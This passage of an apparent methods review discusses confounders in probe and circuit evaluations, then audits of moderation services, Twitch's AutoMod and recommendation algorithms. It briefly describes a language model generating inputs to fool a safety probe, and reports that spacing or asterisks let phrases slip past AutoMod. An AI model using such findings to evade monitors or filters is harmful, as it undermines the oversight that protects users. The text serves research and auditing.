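The overall mean is 0.72, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.0416. The means for the two instruction pairs are 0.62 and 0.82, each 0.10 from the overall mean. With four probes, the instructions account for 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, or 96% of the total, and the facts account for the remaining 4%.

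If the researcher replaces facts B with a set that gives 0.80 and 1.00, each choice accounts for half of the variation, even though changing the instructions still raises the AUROC by 0.20. The method also can't detect a confounder that affects all the probes equally, because it measures differences between scores.

Pooling results from different models can also produce misleading patterns. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the choice of model accounted for 92.3% of the variation in how well circuits performed, and the frequency of the words in the prompts accounted for 3.4%. Across all five models, a circuit's relative size had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its connections that appeared under every condition, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01. The pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between models rather than a general rule about circuits.

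### A minimum standard for circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, as a minimum for reporting a circuit as stable. Researchers whose circuits fall below this threshold should say that the structure may be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and ask for a wider discussion of what it should be. Their own circuits averaged 0.561 under resampling, so many of them would have missed the threshold.

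Two circuits of equal size need to share about 89% of their connections to reach a Jaccard index of 0.8. This is harder for small circuits. Two circuits with seven connections each fail if they differ in one, because their index is 6/8 = 0.75. Two circuits with 100 connections each can differ in 11 and still pass, with an index of 89/111 = 0.802. Requiring 100 resamples makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't make an unstable circuit more likely to pass.

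A more fundamental objection is that overlap is the wrong thing to measure if different circuits perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random sets of these sizes would have an index of about 0.02. Yet with the rest of the network switched off, each circuit ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt.

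When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy was only about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. The 96 shared connections may be especially important, or the many other remaining connections may interfere with the circuit. The Jaccard index can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts all connections equally.

Circuits found from separate samples of the same kind of prompt can differ a lot, even when researchers aren't trying to find different ones. In the largest model that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three such circuits. But across the paper's five models, circuits were about as accurate on test data from another sample as on test data from their own.

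Overlap still matters despite this objection, because researchers also make claims about individual parts. Someone who plans to edit or monitor a particular connection needs to know whether it would still be in the circuit if the sample had been slightly different. For this purpose, the share of resamples in which each connection appears is more useful than one average for the whole circuit. These shares would also distinguish a stable core from connections that appear in only some resamples.

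Transfer is the better test of a claim about what a circuit does. The researcher finds a circuit on each kind of prompt and scores it on all the others, as in the full matrix for probes. Equal performance on one set of prompts is not enough, since Rai and colleagues found many circuits that worked on one variant of a task and failed on another. A sensible standard would therefore require stable connections for claims about connections and successful transfer for claims about function, instead of applying a single threshold of 0.8 to both.

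### Looking for variations nobody thought of

All these methods test only variations that someone has thought of. Leaving out datasets covers only differences between the available datasets, and a reversed set covers only the confounder it reverses. For example, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed all three confounder tests but still failed on role-play answers.

Automatic search can find some of the missing variations. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), a language model reads a description of a probe and writes inputs meant to fool it, then revises them over several rounds using only the probe's outputs. The probe tested was built to flag high-stakes conversations. It raised false alarms on cheap purchases described in legal boilerplate and missed high-stakes administrative tasks described as routine procedures. Researchers can then build a test set that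 varies legal language and actual stakes independently.

For SAE features, the search can be more exhaustive. *From Input to Output* uses an agent that proposes a description of a feature, tests it and revises it. One of the agent's tools can insert every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary into a short template and record which ones activate the feature. The agent then doesn't have to guess the right word, but the tool could still miss a feature that responds only in a longer context.

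Researchers can also search the data they already have. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. Rai and colleagues group a dataset's examples without using task labels, find a circuit for each group, and test whether the circuits behave differently. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and neither can find problems with kinds of input that are missing from the dataset.

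A search for failures can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If a probe misclassifies 30 of 100 generated inputs, its error rate in ordinary use may be far below 30%, because those inputs were generated to cause errors. Finding no failures is also weak evidence if the search was short or the model generating the inputs kept producing similar ones. Someone still has to decide which answers are correct, and a language model can get those labels wrong. If researchers then add the failures to the data used to fit the probe, they need new test inputs to measure the improvement.

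### What to report about the data

A report on an interpretability finding or an audit should state:

- where the fitting, evaluation and reference data came from, how many inputs there were, and how the researchers selected them
- who or what labelled the inputs, by what definition, and how many of each label every dataset contains
- the result for each dataset or kind of input, as well as the average
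- how much the result varies under resampling, with the number of resamples and whether the researchers drew single inputs or whole groups
- which confounders the researchers tested, and how word counts or another simple baseline performed
- whether they froze or refitted the probe, label or circuit for each comparison
- which datasets, prompts and settings they tried and left out
- the kinds of input to which they think the finding applies, and which of these they have not tested

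## Audits of deployed moderation systems

A moderation system decides which messages may stay on a platform. It can over-moderate by removing content the rules allow, or under-moderate by leaving up content the rules forbid. Outside auditors can measure both errors with query access alone, but they have to supply the messages, and the results depend heavily on which messages they pick.

### Scores, removals and paired messages

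Several companies sell moderation as a service. Customers send text through a programming interface (API), receive scores such as 0.83 for hate, and decide what to remove. An auditor can send test text through the same API and record the scores. Other systems work only inside a platform, so the auditor posts from test accounts and records which posts are removed.

An auditor who sees only which posts were removed learns less than one who sees the scores. If a platform removes only posts that score 0.5 or more, the earlier bake-sale posts about the mosque (0.3) and the club (0) both stay up, and the auditor can't tell that the system scores them differently.

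With enough pairs like this, an auditor can find out what a system reacts to without seeing its internals:

effect of a term = average over sentences of [score with the term − score with the alternative]

The two messages in a pair differ in only one term, so if the system gives repeatable scores, any difference between the two scores must come from that term. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct score, only that it should be the same for both messages. The correct scores can differ, for example when a sentence plays on a stereotype about one group and makes little sense about another.

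### Five services, four datasets

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Jigsaw's Perspective API, using about five million queries in 2024. More than a million of these were for SHAP explanations of the errors. The test messages came from four public datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. Civil Comments contains explicit hate in long comments, and HateXplain contains it in short posts. SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contains statements that demean a group without slurs.

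The first table gives each service's AUROC.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.974 | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.792 |
| OpenAI | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| Perspective | 0.972 | 0.702 | 0.739 | 0.829 |
| Microsoft | 0.817 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.670 |
| Google | 0.674 | 0.522 | 0.662 | 0.650 |

The second gives the percentage of harmless messages that each service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful messages that it missed.

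| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |

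The error rates reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen are probably misprints. On a balanced dataset, they would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't fit that accuracy either. Rates of about 3.3% and 56.0% would fit, and would mean that OpenAI's system missed more than half of the hateful messages.

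An auditor who used only HateXplain would conclude that all five services mainly over-moderate, while one who used only ToxiGen would conclude that four of the five mainly under-moderate. Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless messages in HateXplain but only 1.2% of those in ToxiGen.

By AUROC, Google came last and Microsoft second to last on every dataset, while the top three changed places. The order by accuracy was less stable. For example, Perspective had the second-highest accuracy on Civil Comments and HateXplain but the lowest on SBIC. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked hateful messages above harmless ones fairly well (AUROC 0.829), but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones because they scored below the threshold for flagging. That miss rate partly reflects the choice of threshold, which customers can lower to catch more hateful messages.

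The earlier version of the audit covered four of the services and used a dataset called MegaSpeech instead of SBIC. This change alone alters their accuracy ranking. Amazon was the most accurate of the four on SBIC but third on MegaSpeech, where Google came second.

Perspective looks especially good when tested on Civil Comments. Jigsaw reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out data, and Hartmann and colleagues found 0.972 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published. Perspective scored between 0.702 and 0.829 on the other three datasets. Amazon's service scored even higher than Perspective on Civil Comments, and *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon probably trained it on these data.

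### Which groups a service fails

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services over-moderate content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and often miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people. To compare groups, they mixed messages about each group with an equal number of random messages from the same dataset and calculated the AUROC.

These results also vary with the dataset. For both OpenAI (0.72 and 0.95) and Amazon (0.85 and 0.90), LGBTQIA+ people were the group with the lowest score on Civil Comments and the highest on HateXplain. An auditor who used only Civil Comments might tell these companies to work on moderation for LGBTQIA+ people first, while one who used only HateXplain might call it a success. The HateXplain comparison used only 1,748 messages and had no results for disabled or Latin American people.

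Some failures are so large that doubts about the test data matter little. For example, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen messages about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

A second audit, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025), reached almost the opposite verdict on two of the services, finding OpenAI's the least fair of four and Google's the fairest. It used comments from a Jigsaw dataset and from Reddit, and one of its main measures was demographic parity, which compares the share of comments flagged for each group, whether or not the comments are harmful. A service that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others, so it can score well on this measure and still over-moderate badly. The two audits therefore differ more in how they define fairness than in what they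 found about the services' behavior.

### What changing one term revealed

Labelled datasets can make a service look biased when the labels are biased, or when one group's messages are harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also ran a paired test with 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. They placed the terms in 25,738 pairs of sentences built from templates and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

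They subtracted the score with the marginalised group's term from the score with the dominant group's term, so a negative result means the marginalised term raised the score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service and in both sets of sentences. The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, equivalent to a score rising from 0.10 to 0.34. Terms for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

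The size of an identity term's effect depended on the rest of the sentence. Muslim and Jewish terms strongly affected the scores from Amazon's service in harmless sentences but not in hateful ones. A likely reason is that scores cannot exceed 1. If a sentence already scores 0.95, no term can add more than 0.05, so an auditor who tests only hateful sentences may wrongly conclude that identity terms don't affect a service's scores.

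Another limit of paired tests is that they cover only the terms on their lists, so they can miss errors caused by related words. Google's service did poorly on labelled messages about Muslims, but the paired test found no large effect of the Muslim terms. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms.

The datasets may help explain why services learn to react to identity terms. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral identity terms had a hate label. A classifier trained on such data could do well by treating the terms as evidence of hate, much as a probe for harmful requests can succeed by detecting commands.

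Other paired tests change the wording but are meant to keep the meaning. Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 paraphrase comments, and on the Reddit data, OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai then passed most of the comments they had originally flagged. But when the researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand, 16 had become harmless in the paraphrase, so some of the changed decisions were correct.

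### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a tool on the streaming platform Twitch, holds back viewers' live chat messages that it classifies as unacceptable. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited it from the outside in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. They opened streams that only they could see and ran three automated accounts. One posted messages, another recorded what appeared in the chat, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages AutoMod had held.

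Some messages appeared in neither place. Most contained slurs, and Twitch had apparently removed them before they reached AutoMod. The researchers noticed this only by comparing their records with a log of everything they had sent. An auditor who counted only AutoMod's notices would have recorded these removals as misses. Twitch also kept banning the test accounts, so the researchers had to create at least 30.

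The AutoMod audit took over 107,000 comments from four datasets and set AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs to the maximum. Two of the datasets, SBIC and ToxiGen, were also used in the audit of the five services. The other two were DynaHate, which contains messages that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which contains coded hate from Twitter.

| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
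|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |

An auditor's conclusion about AutoMod would depend on the dataset, though each conclusion would be correct for the messages tested. Using only the Implicit Hate Corpus, the auditor would conclude that AutoMod hardly intervenes, since it missed 94% of the hate and rarely blocked anything harmless. ToxiGen would lead to much the same conclusion. On DynaHate, AutoMod would seem to intervene often and at random, because it blocked the same share of hateful and harmless messages. On SBIC, it would seem cautious, catching some hate with few false alarms.

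To find out what AutoMod reacts to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive, slur-free SBIC messages that it had missed and replaced the neutral group names with slurs. This was enough for Twitch to block all 110. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AutoMod had made the same decisions when they sent messages again in a different order. Some of the messages may have been blocked by the filter that acts before AutoMod, so the result describes Twitch's moderation as a whole.

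This works only if the system recognises the word. In a separate test with 50 sensitive phrases, AutoMod blocked every phrase in its normal spelling, but only 22% when the researchers added spaces and 4% when they replaced letters with asterisks.

The hateful messages still deserved removal after the swap, so the test doesn't show whether AutoMod can recognise a harmless use of a sensitive word. To test that, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write educational or empowering statements around 20 sensitive phrases, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely". Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the maximum.

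At the same maximum setting, Twitch's moderation system blocked only 9% of the harmless messages in SBIC. The 98.5% is the error rate for harmless messages chosen because they contain sensitive phrases, not the share of all harmless chat that Twitch blocks. It matters most for people who use such phrases often, for instance when they talk about their own identity.

### When the system changes

An audit describes a system at the time of the test. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but findings can change a great deal over longer periods.

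In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore a collection of prompts that it had first scored in 2020 or earlier. The number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the changes were clear improvements, such as the drop from 0.84 to 0.11 for a sentence fragment that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals".

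The change also affected findings about other systems, because researchers used Perspective to measure how toxic language models are. One measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of a toxic prompt and averages it over many prompts. Pozzobon (2023) reports that this average fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the same text. A hypothetical newer model that scored 0.65 in 2023 would have looked less toxic than GPT-3 when compared with the published 0.75, but slightly more toxic if both models were scored with the same version of Perspective.

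HELM, a public benchmark, kept adding new models without rescoring the old ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models, after HELM had been running for only about six months, one moved from 35th to 23rd place in the ranking by share of toxic text. They recommend keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the old results need rescoring too.

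The same precaution would work for any audit someone wants to repeat, as long as the service still exists. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat these tests on it.

### When the interface differs from the product

An audit conducted through an API may test a different system from the one the public uses. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, checked this for Gemini and ChatGPT. Moderation here means restrictions on the chatbot's own answers, such as refusals or added warnings. In October 2025, the researchers sent the same 100 sensitive statements to each model through its API and through its website. They judged which answer in each pair was more restricted, and had two language models judge the same pairs. The table shows how many of the 100 answers were more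 restricted on the website, followed by how many were more restricted through the API.

| Judge | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that every judge found the website stricter more often. But a split of 6 to 4 could easily be chance, and only Claude's judgments showed a large difference. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, and the study collected only one answer per statement from each interface. Sending each statement to the same interface twice would have shown how much of the difference is ordinary variation. The study gives auditors a good reason to record which interface they used, but it is weak evidence of how much stricter the websites are.

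The gap between API and product can be wider for moderation services, since the platform decides what to do with a score. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) examines decisions instead of labels alone, and notes that a platform may allow a message, flag it, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. A false alarm that a reviewer quickly corrects does less harm than an automatic deletion, but both look the same in an audit of scores.

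### Disputed labels

Calculating error rates also requires knowing which messages are hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had annotators sort posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Averages by language ranged from 0.36 to 0.65.

Most datasets give each post a single label, which hides disagreement among annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain and argues that majority labels can override the norms of the affected communities, for instance on reclaimed slurs. If the majority is wrong about such a post, an audit will count a correct moderation decision as an error. Using several datasets only partly solves this, because annotators may behave differently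 in each. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that the kind of majority behind a label varied considerably between moderation datasets.

Labeling errors in the test data affect small findings more than large ones. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the services' errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Among Perspective's misses, they judged 11% not hateful after all and were unsure about another 12%. If the same shares applied to ToxiGen alone, leaving out all of these messages would lower Perspective's miss rate there from 75% to about 70%, so it would still miss most of the hateful messages. A similar correction could easily erase Amazon's lead over OpenAI on the same dataset, where their accuracies were 70.4% and 70.3%.

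Auditors often avoid disputes by keeping only messages on which annotators agree. For the main Twitch results, Shukla and colleagues counted an SBIC message as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive. AutoMod caught an even smaller share when they accepted less agreement, so using only clear cases made the system look better.

They are also less typical of the decisions that moderators find hard. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) presents a benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky. Its two annotators agreed on every post in the "safe" group but disagreed on 120 "near-moderated" posts and 163 that Bluesky had moderated. Most of the disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

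### Unknown traffic

Even with perfect labels, an outsider rarely knows what mix of messages a system handles. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages in the Twitch audit, but this is an average over four datasets. A larger share of DynaHate would have moved the average towards 41%, and a larger share of the Implicit Hate Corpus would have moved it towards 6%. Neither figure is an estimate for real Twitch chat, where messages are also part of conversations.

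The proportion of hateful messages in the test data matters just as much. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service flagged 7.5% of harmless comments and missed 8.1% of hateful ones. At these error rates, about 92% of the comments it flags in a balanced dataset would be hateful. But if a platform received 10,000 comments, of which 100 were hateful, the service would flag 92 of the hateful comments and about 743 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 89% of the flagged comments would be harmless.

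The service is no worse in the second case, but a platform that deleted everything the service flagged would mostly be deleting harmless comments. An auditor who knew the platform's mix of harmful and harmless comments could reweight the results to match it, but the error rates measured in the audit would also have to hold for that platform's comments. Amazon's false-alarm rate ranged from 7.2% to 44.2% across the four datasets.

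## Audits of deployed recommendation systems

A recommendation system chooses which posts or videos to show each user. What an account watches can affect what the system shows it next, so the test input in a recommendation audit is the account's whole history. In the moderation audits, by contrast, researchers could test each message separately.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, describe this as a loop. The system A takes the account's visible attributes S, such as age and location, and its history H so far, and picks the next item Z partly at random. The user responds with an action B, such as a like, and both join the history:

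Z_t ~ A(S, H_{t−1})

H_t = H_{t−1} + (Z_t, B_t)

Suppose two accounts watch the same 50 cooking videos and then both receive a video about food prices. If one watches it and the other skips it, their later recommendations may diverge. The auditor chose the first 50 videos and the rule for skipping, but the platform supplied the later videos, so much of the test data comes from the system under test.

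Accounts' feeds also differ by chance. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts with identical settings and behaviour at the same time. The hashtags of the two accounts' videos had an average Jaccard index of 10%, compared with about 20% for videos within one account's feed. Comparing a single pair of accounts therefore gives weak evidence that any one difference between them affects their recommendations.

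Audit findings also depend on the location, the language and the part of the platform tested. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan using computers inside the country, with Kyrgyz set as the preferred language, and recorded recommendations from four sources: the homepage, search results, autoplay and the sidebar. It used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next.

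Auditors cannot test a recommendation system on every possible watch history. YouTube lists at least 40 recommendations beside each video, so there are at least 40¹⁰ (about 10 quadrillion) ways to follow them for ten steps, and testing each one would require a separate account.

### One audit, step by step

Most auditors use sock-puppet accounts, which researchers run to see what a platform shows a user of a chosen kind. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, give a full account of such an audit. (*Nature* later published it as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026).)

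1. **Accounts.** Each week, the researchers opened 21 new accounts. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts were Democratic and three Republican. Three neutral accounts were in Georgia. Software gave every account a false location in its state.
2. **Conditioning.** On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos that favoured its party. Neutral accounts skipped this step.
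3. **Recommendations.** For six days, the accounts watched TikTok's "For You" feed in batches of ten videos, pausing for an hour between batches to avoid bot detection.
4. **Labelling.** Three language models voted on whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked.
5. **Comparison.** The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and compared equal numbers of recommendations.

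The researchers made 567 runs over 27 weeks but could use only 323, because TikTok shut down some accounts and internet outages stopped others. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The skew appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers allowed for likes, views, shares, comments and followers.

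This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one location or on the popularity of the videos, but it may depend on the type of channel used to condition the accounts. The largest Democratic channels in the data belonged mostly to politicians, talk shows and news outlets, while more of the largest Republican ones belonged to independent influencers. If the conditioning videos differed in the same way, the Republican accounts had also watched more influencers, and TikTok's system may have responded to that. Conditioning some accounts on Democratic influencers and others on Republican news outlets would help to separate the effect of party from the effect of channel type.

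The models' labels also cover only the 23% of distinct recommended videos that had an English transcript, although the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a large sample of videos without one.

### Varying the design of the audit

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, varied the audit method on the same platform. Each account watched 32 training videos, either popular ones (5.9 million views on average) or obscure ones on the same topics (25,000 views). It then watched one "seed" video, again popular or obscure, and followed the recommendations for ten steps. The researchers collected eight sets of recommendations for each combination and split them into two groups of four. The table shows the recommended videos' average views, in millions.

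| Training videos | Seed video | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Popular | 7.15 | 10.71 |
| Popular | Obscure | 4.32 | 7.78 |
| Obscure | Popular | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Obscure | Obscure | 1.80 | 1.72 |

Chandio and colleagues used the first group to measure the effect of the training videos (2.2 to 2.5 million views) and the second to measure the effect of the seed (2.9 to 3.2 million). They concluded that the seed matters more, because YouTube's system gives extra weight to the latest video.

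The table only partly supports this conclusion. In the second group, changing the training videos made a difference of about 6 million views, roughly twice the effect of changing the seed. If those runs were done at different times, changes on YouTube may explain some of this difference. The study also used only one popular and one obscure seed. It shows that both choices matter, but it doesn't reliably show which matters more.

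The number of steps had a larger effect. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. An auditor who recorded only the first list would find a stronger bias towards popular videos on YouTube than one who continued to the tenth step.

Chandio and colleagues found no significant effect of watching only part of each video, or of using browser cookies instead of a logged-in account. They recommend both as ways to save money, but some of their tests were too small to rule out a substantial effect. For watching a quarter of each video instead of half, the 95% confidence interval reached 1.53 million views, about the same as one of their two estimates for the seed (1.51 million). Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system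 using counterfactual bots*, did find a difference between logged-in and logged-out accounts in how similar recommendations were to past viewing.

Design choices like these may explain why one audit found that YouTube's recommendations lean right and another found that they lean left. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes the second as earlier work by the same team. Chandio and colleagues note that the two YouTube audits differed in how they handled accounts, how much of each video they watched and how they chose seeds. Their own results make the choice of seeds a more likely cause than watch time.

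In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok, using 17 scenarios. In each scenario, a control account and a test account watched up to 250 videos per session over four sessions. The earlier audits had found that following a creator changed the feed most, but they found that watching videos for longer had the strongest effect. However, TikTok's records for most accounts contained no likes or follows, so the system may never have received those actions.

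The researchers' conclusions also depended on how they measured personalisation. They expected personalisation to bring less popular videos into the feed. When test accounts watched randomly chosen videos for longer, the popularity of their recommendations fell by 2%, compared with 38% for the controls, which suggests that watching longer weakens personalisation. Measured by hashtags, however, the feeds of test and control accounts grew about 2% further apart, which suggests that watching longer strengthens it. When the researchers repeated selected scenarios with new accounts soon afterwards, the results did not differ significantly.

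Morosini and colleagues varied the accounts on a larger scale, running 1,120 accounts on X over 24 days in November 2024. A language model chose each account's actions by playing one of 14 personas, each with its own background and politics. The 80 accounts for each persona had the same instructions, but some presented a different age, gender or location to X, much as the paired messages in the moderation audits differed in one term.

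Overall, X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. Changing an account's age, gender or location had almost no effect on average but, as with steering vectors, the average hid effects that differed between personas and sometimes went in opposite directions. Significant effects for single personas were about twice as common as chance would produce, so perhaps half are false positives, but joint tests also showed that the effects differed between personas.

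Morosini and colleagues compare accounts with the same persona, and argue that any bias in the language model's behaviour therefore cancels out. This keeps the comparison valid but doesn't ensure that its results apply to real people. If the effect of an attribute depends on the persona, a persona that behaves unlike the users it represents may show an effect that none of them experience.

### Drift compared with what?

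*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps.

For very-right accounts, the first video on the homepage was very right 65.5% of the time. The share of very-right videos in their recommendations was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start, with no comparable rise for very-left accounts. The very-right videos themselves became only slightly more extreme, with their average rising from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

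Across all accounts, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. This share is small, but each account received about 80 recommendations, so 36.1% of the accounts received at least one from these channels.

The audit by Hosseinmardi and colleagues seems to contradict this. They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three, the counterfactual bots, took the top sidebar recommendation, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined preference as

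preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

On average, the counterfactual bots watched less partisan videos than the real users did. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommendations had, if anything, a moderating influence.

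A hypothetical example shows how both audits can be correct. Suppose 60% of the videos a person watches are very right. A bot with the same history follows the recommendations, and very-right videos make up 20% of them at first and 27% after 20 steps. For a bot with a centrist history, the share is 3%. An auditor who compares the first bot's initial and final shares will report a relative increase of 35%. One who compares the first bot's 27% with the centrist bot's 3% will report that partisan viewers get nine times as much partisan content. One who compares the first bot with the person will report that the system has a moderating effect.

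The comparison with a real person is limited because some of the videos in the person's history probably came from YouTube's recommendations. The method shows what would happen if the person left every choice to the system, but not what the person would have watched without it. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the browsing records covered only desktop computers.

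A second experiment measured how long a viewing history keeps affecting YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, regardless of how many the bot had watched before the switch. On the homepage, some remained even after 90 more videos, and they declined more slowly for bots with the longer history. An auditor's estimate of how long a history matters would therefore depend on whether they recorded the sidebar or the homepage.

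### Evidence from real users

Researchers can also ask people to donate records of what a platform showed them. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study by Zannettou and colleagues that used donations from 347 TikTok users. These users did not finish most of the videos they watched, whereas the default account in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues watched every video to the end, or for two minutes if the video was longer than that. Donated data can therefore show where a scripted account behaves unrealistically. They can also cover several parts of a platform at once, as in a 2021 data donation from YouTube users, where the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found considerable differences between the platform's components.

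People who donate their data choose whether to take part and what to watch. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, warn that such samples may be unrepresentative, and that unobserved differences between users make it hard to trace a result to any one attribute. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, therefore presents its findings as a description of users' experience rather than an estimate of the algorithm's effects.

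Experiments with real users can provide causal evidence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because the platform already let users choose between the feeds.

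Switching to the algorithmic feed moved the opinions of people who had previously used the chronological feed in a conservative direction on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on people who already used it, although this group was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continue to see after switching it off.

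That explanation fits the evidence, but the two groups also contained different people. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the researchers randomised within each group, not between them. People who had opted for the chronological feed may react more strongly to the algorithm.

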